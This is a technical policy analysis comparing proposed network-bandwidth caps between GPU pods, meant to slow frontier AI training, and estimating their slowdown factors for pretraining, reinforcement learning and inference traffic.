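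At 1 Gb/s, sending all the weights takes about as long as four of INTELLECT-2's 22-minute training rounds. The pods keep using the old version until the next one is complete, so their weights would be between four and eight rounds old. That is slightly longer than the delays in the small test. At 1 Mb/s, a single transfer would take about 4,000 rounds, which rules out RL across pods unless the developer sends much less data.

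*SparseRL-Sync* sends only the weights that have changed since the last version, together with their positions, so the pods end up with exactly the same weights as after a full transfer. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains why so few weights change. RL adjusts weights in very small steps, and the 16-bit format used for inference is too coarse to register most of them. Near 0.02, for example, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00012 apart. INTELLECT-2's learning rate was 0.0000003, and a typical step is about that size, so a weight would need about 400 steps in the same direction to reach the next value. The trainer keeps a more precise copy in which the small steps add up, but in any one step only about one in 400 weights of this size changes in the 16-bit version.

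With updates 100 times smaller, a pod would need about 5 MB/s (40 Mb/s) to receive a new version every 22 minutes. A cap of 1 Gb/s is far above that, so it would hardly slow RL. A cap of 1 Mb/s would still make transfers too slow. One update would take 15 hours, during which the trainer would complete about 40 more rounds and change many more weights, so the next update would be larger. A 15-hour transfer could be acceptable if rounds were longer, for example if each attempt were a task that took an AI agent a day.

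Exceptions for loading models matter more for RL than for other training. The one-way fast period that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest would stop pods from exchanging gradients, but it would still let in new weights. At 400 Gb/s, 671 GB of weights would arrive in 13 seconds. With one fast period every 48 hours, the pods would fall about 130 rounds behind, far more than anyone has tested. More frequent periods would make RL feasible. Having inspectors check the weights before each transfer would prevent this use of the exception.

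### How much training this allows

In RL, the trainer still needs fast links to compute gradients and update the weights. If it fits in one pod, no gradients cross between pods. At INTELLECT-2's ratio of generation to training compute, one training pod can keep 4.5 equally fast pods busy generating attempts, so an RL run can use the computing power of about 5.5 pods before the trainer becomes the bottleneck. With GB200 racks as the pods, that is about 1.2 × 10^25 operations a year, compared with 2.3 × 10^24 for one rack. The number of pods would probably be higher in practice, because chips usually reach a smaller share of their peak speed when generating text than when training.

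Beyond that point, the developer needs several training pods, which must exchange either gradients or the less frequent updates of low-communication training. For a model with 32 billion weights, the gradients total 128 GB at 32-bit precision. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* proposes a separate method for compressing this traffic, so the 5.5 pods are not a firm limit.

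The cap's effect on a whole training project depends on how much of the computing goes to RL. Rahman regards pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, as the phase that needs the most computing and communication, and RL as easier to distribute. Suppose a developer training a model from scratch splits its computing equally between the two, and generating attempts takes 82% of the RL half. The cap then leaves 41% of the work unaffected. If it slows everything else a hundredfold, the project still takes about 59 times as many chip-hours.

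A cap constrains a developer much less if it already has a strong pretrained model. INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 started from open models that other companies had trained. INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and outperformed some open models more than six times its size. Clymer (2026), in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, doubts that limits on communication would slow RL much, because so much of RL is inference. The figures above support this view for a cap of 1 Gb/s, but much less for 1 Mb/s, at least for models as large as DeepSeek-V3.

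Generating synthetic data (text that one model produces to train another) needs even less communication, because the pods can use the same weights throughout. Lucid Computing estimates that a GB200 rack serving a 6-trillion-weight model can generate about 100,000 tokens per second, which is 0.2 to 0.4 MB/s of outgoing text. In 18 days, a hundred such racks could generate as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. Any cap that prevented this would also restrict service to users, since the traffic is the same. The cap would still limit pretraining a large model on that much text, but it would not limit fine-tuning. One rack could generate a billion tokens in about three hours, and another could fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B on them in nine hours.

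## The caps that have been proposed, put on one scale

Scher and Thiergart propose a cap of 1 Mb/s for a pod of 128 H100s. Lucid Computing proposes 1 Gb/s for a rack of 72 GB200s, about 700 times as much for the same computing power. Both expect their cap to slow frontier training at least a hundredfold. The caps differ so much mainly because Scher and Thiergart assume a model that fits in one pod, while Lucid Computing assumes one that needs 16 pods or more. A rack serving text at full speed needs about ten times what the stricter cap allows and about one-eightieth of what the looser one allows.

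### Bandwidth per unit of computing power

To compare the caps, we can divide each one by the computing power of the pod it applies to. By peak 16-bit speed, a GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s, a B200 as 2.3 and an A100 as 0.32, so a rack of 72 GB200s is 182 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart's cap is then 0.0078 Mb/s per H100-equivalent in each direction, and Lucid Computing's is 5.5 Mb/s.

Stating a cap per H100-equivalent works well for inference, because a pod with twice the computing power serves about twice as much text. It works less well for training, because a pod that exchanges gradients sends one value per weight whether it has 64 chips or 1,024. The same cap per H100-equivalent is therefore looser for a large pod than for a small one, and it means little without the pod size.

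Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a hard limit of 1 MB/s between nodes, but how strict that is depends on how much compute each node has. Their test nodes had two A100s each, which makes the limit 13 Mb/s per H100-equivalent. They also estimate inference traffic for a node of 72 GPUs. If those are GB200s, the same limit is only 0.044 Mb/s per H100-equivalent, about 290 times stricter.

### Models that fit in one pod

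Scher and Thiergart start from the 131 GB/s that each pod needs for ordinary data parallelism in the Llama 3.1 405B run. They then assume that low-communication training lets copies of the model exchange updates 100 times less often and makes each update 100 times smaller. The reduction in frequency is based on the original DiLoCo experiments and a later test on a model with 1.1 billion weights, in which taking 125 local steps between exchanges did slightly worse than ordinary training. The reduction in size is based on CocktailSGD, which compressed gradients 117-fold, but only in fine-tuning. Together, these reductions lower the requirement to 13.1 MB/s. A cap would have to be 0.13 MB/s, or about 1 Mb/s, to slow that run a hundredfold.

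Scher and Thiergart call the result an illustration and the 10,000-fold saving a large source of error. Later runs have achieved part of that saving. Covenant-72B cut outgoing traffic about 2,200-fold. Import AI (2025) describes DiLoCoX, a version of DiLoCo that trained a 107-billion-weight model over 1 Gb/s links, 357 times faster than ordinary gradient exchange and with negligible loss of quality. Those links would have slowed ordinary training at least 357-fold, so a cap that severely slows one training method can slow another much less.

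Rahman asks how much hardware a developer would need for a run of 10^25 operations if no node has more than about 16 H100-equivalents. The connection speeds in this model are internet speeds, but they can be read as caps. The useful computing is the total computing multiplied by an efficiency factor η, where

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- η_H accounts for training alone for H steps and equals 1 − α × log10(H), with α at about 0.05 for a model of 250 billion weights.
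- η_comp accounts for compressed updates and is set at 0.99.
- η_rep accounts for averaging many copies, usually the largest loss.
- η_act accounts for compressed activations and applies only if the model is split across nodes.

Rahman also limits every run to 740 days. If hardware and software keep improving and budgets keep growing, a developer who starts later eventually overtakes one who started early, so the longest sensible run is 1 divided by the sum of the three growth rates. Rahman gets 740 days by assuming a strict treaty under which hardware improves by 6% a year, software improves by 50% and budgets grow by 3%. At today's growth rates the limit would be about 4.5 months, and the developer would need more than five times as many nodes, before counting the losses from averaging more copies.

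On these assumptions, the cheapest suitable hardware costs $12.9 million at 1 Gb/s per node, $30.7 million at 100 Mb/s, $118.6 million at 30 Mb/s and $2.79 billion at 10 Mb/s. The node counts can be turned into slowdown factors. At 100 Mb/s the developer needs 34 nodes with an η of 0.37, which do as much useful work as 12.6 nodes without losses. The slowdown factor is therefore 34/12.6, or 2.7. It is 1.3 at 1 Gb/s, 13 at 30 Mb/s and about 245 at 10 Mb/s. (About half of the 13 comes from the choice of A100s, which lack 8-bit arithmetic.)

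The jump at 10 Mb/s is doubtful. From 1 Gb/s down to 30 Mb/s, the developer exchanges updates less often as links slow, so H rises from 2 to 61. Continuing that pattern to 10 Mb/s would require an H of about 190, and DiLoCo has worked with an H of 500 on small models. The $2.79 billion figure comes from a configuration in which H is only 4, each copy is split across two nodes, and the chips compute about 1% of the time. Rahman writes elsewhere in the paper that DiLoCo remains workable at lower speeds with more compression and more local steps. A 245-fold slowdown is therefore probably too high an estimate for a developer who makes full use of DiLoCo.

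The losses from averaging are extrapolated from much smaller experiments. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* gives a simpler rule. Going from one copy to eight has the same effect as cutting computing by a factor of 1.5, and extrapolating this to 10,000 copies gives a factor of 6. For 34 copies, the rule gives a factor of 2, somewhat below the 2.7 from Rahman's model.

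Rahman nonetheless rejects bandwidth caps as a policy, arguing that governments cannot keep developers from buying fast internet connections. That objection applies to the public internet but not to network equipment in a data centre that inspectors can visit, a distinction Sarbakysh and Moskvin also draw.

### Models that need many pods

Lucid Computing bases its estimate on the 60-trillion-weight model described earlier, with 4 trillion weights active. One copy fills 36 racks, or 16 if it can also use the servers' main memory, and these racks must exchange activations for every token. The company has not yet built its planned prototype or tested it against attacks, and it produced the estimates with an AI research tool.

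The random routing that Lucid Computing also requires makes these exchanges much slower. If only one pod in 16 holds the next group of layers, a message has to be sent 16 times on average before it arrives at a useful place. Every misdirected message also uses up some pod's capped bandwidth. The slowdown factor is then at least

τ × 2 × (S − 1) × b / (f × cap)

where τ is the number of tokens per second that a pod would process without a cap, S is the number of pods per copy, b is the number of bytes in one activation, and f is the fraction of pods that can use a given message. Lucid Computing sets τ at 12,000, b at about 32 KB (a width of 16,384) and the cap at 125 MB/s. With 16 pods per copy and f = 1/16, the formula gives about 1,500. Compressing the activations fourfold lowers this to about 370, the basis for the headline figure of at least 350. Without random routing, f is 1, and the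 factor is 94 with 16 pods per copy or 220 with 36. Fourfold compression brings the 94 down to about 24. These results agree with the company's own, which are 90 to 220 without random routing and as low as about 25 with compression.

However, the τ of 12,000 is too high. It implies that a rack's peak is 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, twice the 360 quadrillion that ordinary training can use. Correcting this halves τ and every slowdown factor. The headline figure falls from about 370 to 190, and the result without random routing falls to between 47 and 110, or 12 with compression. The capped run still takes the same time, because the network determines how long it takes. Lucid Computing calculates that with random routing and fourfold compression, 10,000 racks would need about four years, at an opportunity cost of $50 billion to $100 billion.

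Compression matters even more. Pluralis-8B used about 100-fold compression throughout pretraining, whereas Lucid Computing, citing results from fine-tuning small models, treats fourfold compression of activations as generous and eightfold as speculative. The next table applies the corrected formula to models of three sizes, keeping the width and the proportion of active weights constant. It leaves out the exchange of updates between copies of the model.

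| Total weights | Racks per copy | Cap of 1 Gb/s alone | With random routing | Random routing, 4-fold compression | Random routing, 100-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 trillion | 2 | 31 | 50 | 12 | none |
| 12 trillion | 4 | 47 | 150 | 37 | 1.5 |
| 60 trillion | 16 | 47 | 750 | 190 | 7.5 |

Model size makes little difference unless routing is random. Random routing slows a larger model much more, because a smaller share of the pods holds each layer. A model of today's frontier size slows only 12-fold if the developer can compress activations fourfold, so the headline figure applies only to a large jump in model size.

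With 100-fold compression, the exchange of updates is no longer negligible. Suppose each copy processes 4 million tokens per step and exchanges updates every 30 steps with the compression used for Covenant-72B. Each rack of the 60-trillion-weight model would send about 100 GB per round, which takes 14 minutes at 1 Gb/s, while the computing takes 21 minutes. With the activations included, the network would be busy only slightly longer than the chips, so the cap alone would hardly slow the run. With random routing, the slowdown would be about 18-fold. No one has shown that either kind of compression works on a model of this size, let alone both together.

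The design therefore depends heavily on the random routing, which has a weakness that Lucid Computing points out. An operator who can choose which pods share a router could put all the pods with the same layers behind one router, so that every message would reach a useful pod. The company proposes that auditors reassign pods to routers at random, even as often as weekly, since moving a pod's training state of 14 to 30 TB through the cap takes 30 to 70 hours. But a weekly reshuffle would leave 100 to 140 hours a week for training, making the run only 1.2 to 1.7 times as long. To preserve the 16-fold penalty, auditors would have to reshuffle about once a day, before the operator could finish moving the data.

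### The caps side by side

The table shows the proposed caps and the connection speeds from Rahman's model on the common scale. The factors for Lucid Computing include the correction above.

| Cap or connection speed | Applies to | Mb/s per H100-equivalent | Training run assumed | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export limit of 2022, 300 GB/s each way | one H100 | 2,400,000 | DeepSeek-V3 | at most about 1.3 |
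| Rahman, 1 Gb/s | 16 H100s | 62 | 10^25 operations | 1.3 |
| Rahman, 300 Mb/s | 16 H100s | 19 | 10^25 operations | 1.8 |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 1 MB/s | 2 A100s | 13 | small fine-tuning job | about 5 to 20 with DiLoCo |
| Rahman, 100 Mb/s | 16 GH200s | 6.2 | 10^25 operations | 2.7 |
| Lucid Computing, 1 Gb/s | 72 GB200s | 5.5 | 60 trillion weights | 190 with random routing, 12 without |
| Rahman, 30 Mb/s | 50 A100s | 1.9 | 10^25 operations | 13 |
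| Rahman, 10 Mb/s | 16 GH200s | 0.62 | 10^25 operations | 245 (probably too high) |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 1 MB/s | 72 GB200s | 0.044 | none | not estimated |
| Scher and Thiergart, 1 Mb/s | 128 H100s | 0.0078 | Llama 3.1 405B | about 100 |

At about 6 Mb/s per H100-equivalent, the slowdown factor is 2.7 in Rahman's estimate and 190 in Lucid Computing's, mostly because the two runs have to send different amounts of data. Rahman's developer trains a model with 160 billion weights that fits in one node. The node processes about 13,000 tokens per second, so a 100 Mb/s link can carry about 950 bytes per token, or about 1 byte per billion operations. That is enough for the occasional compressed updates. In Lucid Computing's example, each token crosses 15 boundaries in both directions and generates about 1 MB of traffic before compression, or 41 bytes per billion operations. Random routing raises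 this to about 660 bytes per billion operations.

The 2.7 slowdown also has a different cause. In Rahman's model, the chips keep computing even with a 100 Mb/s link, and the loss comes from averaging 34 copies that have diverged. In Lucid Computing's model, the chips wait for the network, and Lucid assumes no loss in quality. A faster link would remove most of the slowdown in Lucid's model, but it would reduce the slowdown in Rahman's only by letting the copies exchange updates more often.

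Covenant-72B is a real training run at nearly the same point on the scale. Lidin and colleagues assume an upload limit of 110 Mb/s for each participant's eight B200s, or 6 Mb/s per H100-equivalent, and the run lost little time to waiting. As in Rahman's scenario, the model fitted on one participant's machines. But the download limit was higher, at 27 Mb/s per H100-equivalent. If a cap had also held downloads to 5.5 Mb/s per H100-equivalent, and no server had combined the updates first, each participant would have spent about 50 minutes fetching 38 GB of updates from the others after every 20 minutes of computing. The run would have taken about 3.5 times as long.

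### Room for inference

The traffic estimates for running models can go on the same scale, and three new measurements extend them. The Decoder reports that four GB300 racks together handled 2.49 million tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1 in the MLPerf benchmark. At 2 bytes per token, each rack needs 1.2 MB/s, close to the earlier estimates. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* describes a service with much lower throughput per chip, where each B200 generates 255 tokens per second with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and each user receives 75. At the other extreme, Nvidia advertises 60,000 tokens per second on one B200 with gpt-oss, a small open model.

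| Use | Mb/s per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 75 tokens per second for each user | 0.014 |
| Large model, text at full throughput | 0.06–0.08 |
| H100s that only process prompts | 0.11 |
| Text with a generous allowance for encryption and retries | 0.22–0.26 |
| Small model, Nvidia's peak | 0.42 |
| Agents that resend their whole history | 0.8–1.6 |
| Requests consisting mostly of images | 1.3–2.6 |
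| Image generation, peaks in the 2026 hardware test | 4.4 |

Scher and Thiergart's cap of 0.0078 is lower than the figure in every row. A GB200 rack serving text at full throughput needs 10 to 14 Mb/s, so a cap of 1 Mb/s would cut its output by at least 90%. Even the service with 75 tokens per second for each user would need more than 2 Mb/s for 72 B200s, and scaling the cap to the rack's computing power would raise it to only 1.4 Mb/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend a default of 1 to 10 Mb/s, the top of which would be just enough for the less demanding text services at full throughput. Their hard limit of 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s) would limit a rack to between 55% and 80% of its text output.

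Lucid Computing's cap is high enough for everything in the table, though image generation comes close to the limit. If traffic grows in proportion to computing power, a GB200 rack generating images would peak at about 800 Mb/s. The random routing would still be a problem for agents.

How much room this leaves depends on how far the developer can cut communication. For the Llama run on pods of 128 H100s with ordinary gradient exchange, a cap of 81 Mb/s per H100-equivalent slows training a hundredfold. That cap is about 1,000 times what full-speed text needs and 30 times what image-heavy requests need. If the developer cuts communication 400-fold, as in the Streaming DiLoCo test, the same slowdown requires a cap of 0.2 Mb/s, which is about three times what text needs but too low for images. With SparseLoCo's 2,200-fold reduction, it requires a cap of 0.037 Mb/s, about half of what text needs.

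If the goal is only to slow the SparseLoCo run tenfold, the cap can be higher, at 0.37 Mb/s per H100-equivalent. That is about five times what text requests need, but image-heavy requests would still exceed it several times over.

### Larger runs, different pods and better compression

The Llama run is small by current standards. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, 13 times as many as the Llama run, and the computing used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A larger run uses more pods, but the useful batch size grows more slowly than the number of pods, so each pod has to exchange gradients more often.

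Suppose a developer wants to complete 5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days using a dense model with the same ratio of tokens to weights as Llama. The model has 1.5 trillion weights, and its training state just fits in a GB200 rack if the developer uses compact number formats. The run needs about 890 racks. If the batch size follows Bergsma and colleagues' scaling formula, each batch contains 30 million tokens, and each rack needs about 700 GB/s for ordinary gradient exchange. The next table gives the cap that slows each run a hundredfold, in Mb/s per H100-equivalent, for different pod sizes and savings in communication.

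| Run and pod size | Ordinary exchange | 400-fold savings | 2,200-fold savings | 10,000-fold savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, pods of 64 H100s | 160 | 0.41 | 0.074 | 0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, pods of 128 H100s | 81 | 0.20 | 0.037 | 0.0081 |
| 5 × 10^26 operations, GB200 racks | 310 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.031 |
| 5 × 10^26 operations, pods of 1,024 H100-equivalents | 55 | 0.14 | 0.025 | 0.0055 |

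For the larger run in racks, a cap at twice the bandwidth that text needs would still slow a developer with 2,200-fold savings by a factor of 100. At 10,000-fold savings, the cap would have to be about half of what text needs to have the same effect. The permissible cap depends more on the savings a regulator allows for than on the size of the run. A 13-fold larger run raises the cap about fourfold, while going from 400-fold to 10,000-fold savings lowers it by a factor of 25.

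Halving the pod size doubles the permissible cap per chip, since a pod's gradient traffic stays the same while its inference traffic halves. Pods have a minimum size because they still have to serve the model efficiently. Larger pods lower both the permissible cap per chip and the maximum slowdown.

A developer can undo the advantage of a larger run by using fewer racks for longer. If 89 racks train for two and a half years instead of 890 for 90 days, each rack handles ten times as many tokens per step and the permissible cap falls tenfold. The run then has 89 pods, so no cap can slow it by more than a factor of 89. The developer would also lose less computing to averaging. By the rule that Epoch AI extrapolates, averaging multiplies the computing needed by about 3.8 with 890 copies and about 2.4 with 89.

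These calculations assume that a copy of the model fits in one pod. Rahman's results show what happens when a run is too large for that. All rows below assume 100 Mb/s for a node of about 16 H100-equivalents, or roughly 6 Mb/s per H100-equivalent. The last column also counts the harm from training a model that is too small for the compute used because a larger one does not fit.

| Target, operations | Nodes | Hardware cost | Slowdown factor | Including the harm from a small model |
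|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | $6.3 million | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $30.7 million | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 13 | 41 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 37 | 180 |

At 10^26 operations, the developer trains a model of only 180 billion weights on about 50 times the ideal amount of data. The result is as good as a well-proportioned model trained with 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The same bandwidth that barely hinders a run of 10^24 operations therefore slows a run 100 times larger by a factor of about 180, close to the corrected figure for Lucid Computing's design. This is the least certain part of Rahman's model because it extrapolates furthest from the experiments. Rahman also notes that more cautious assumptions about activation compression would nearly halve the quality-adjusted computing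 of a run with 2,000 nodes.
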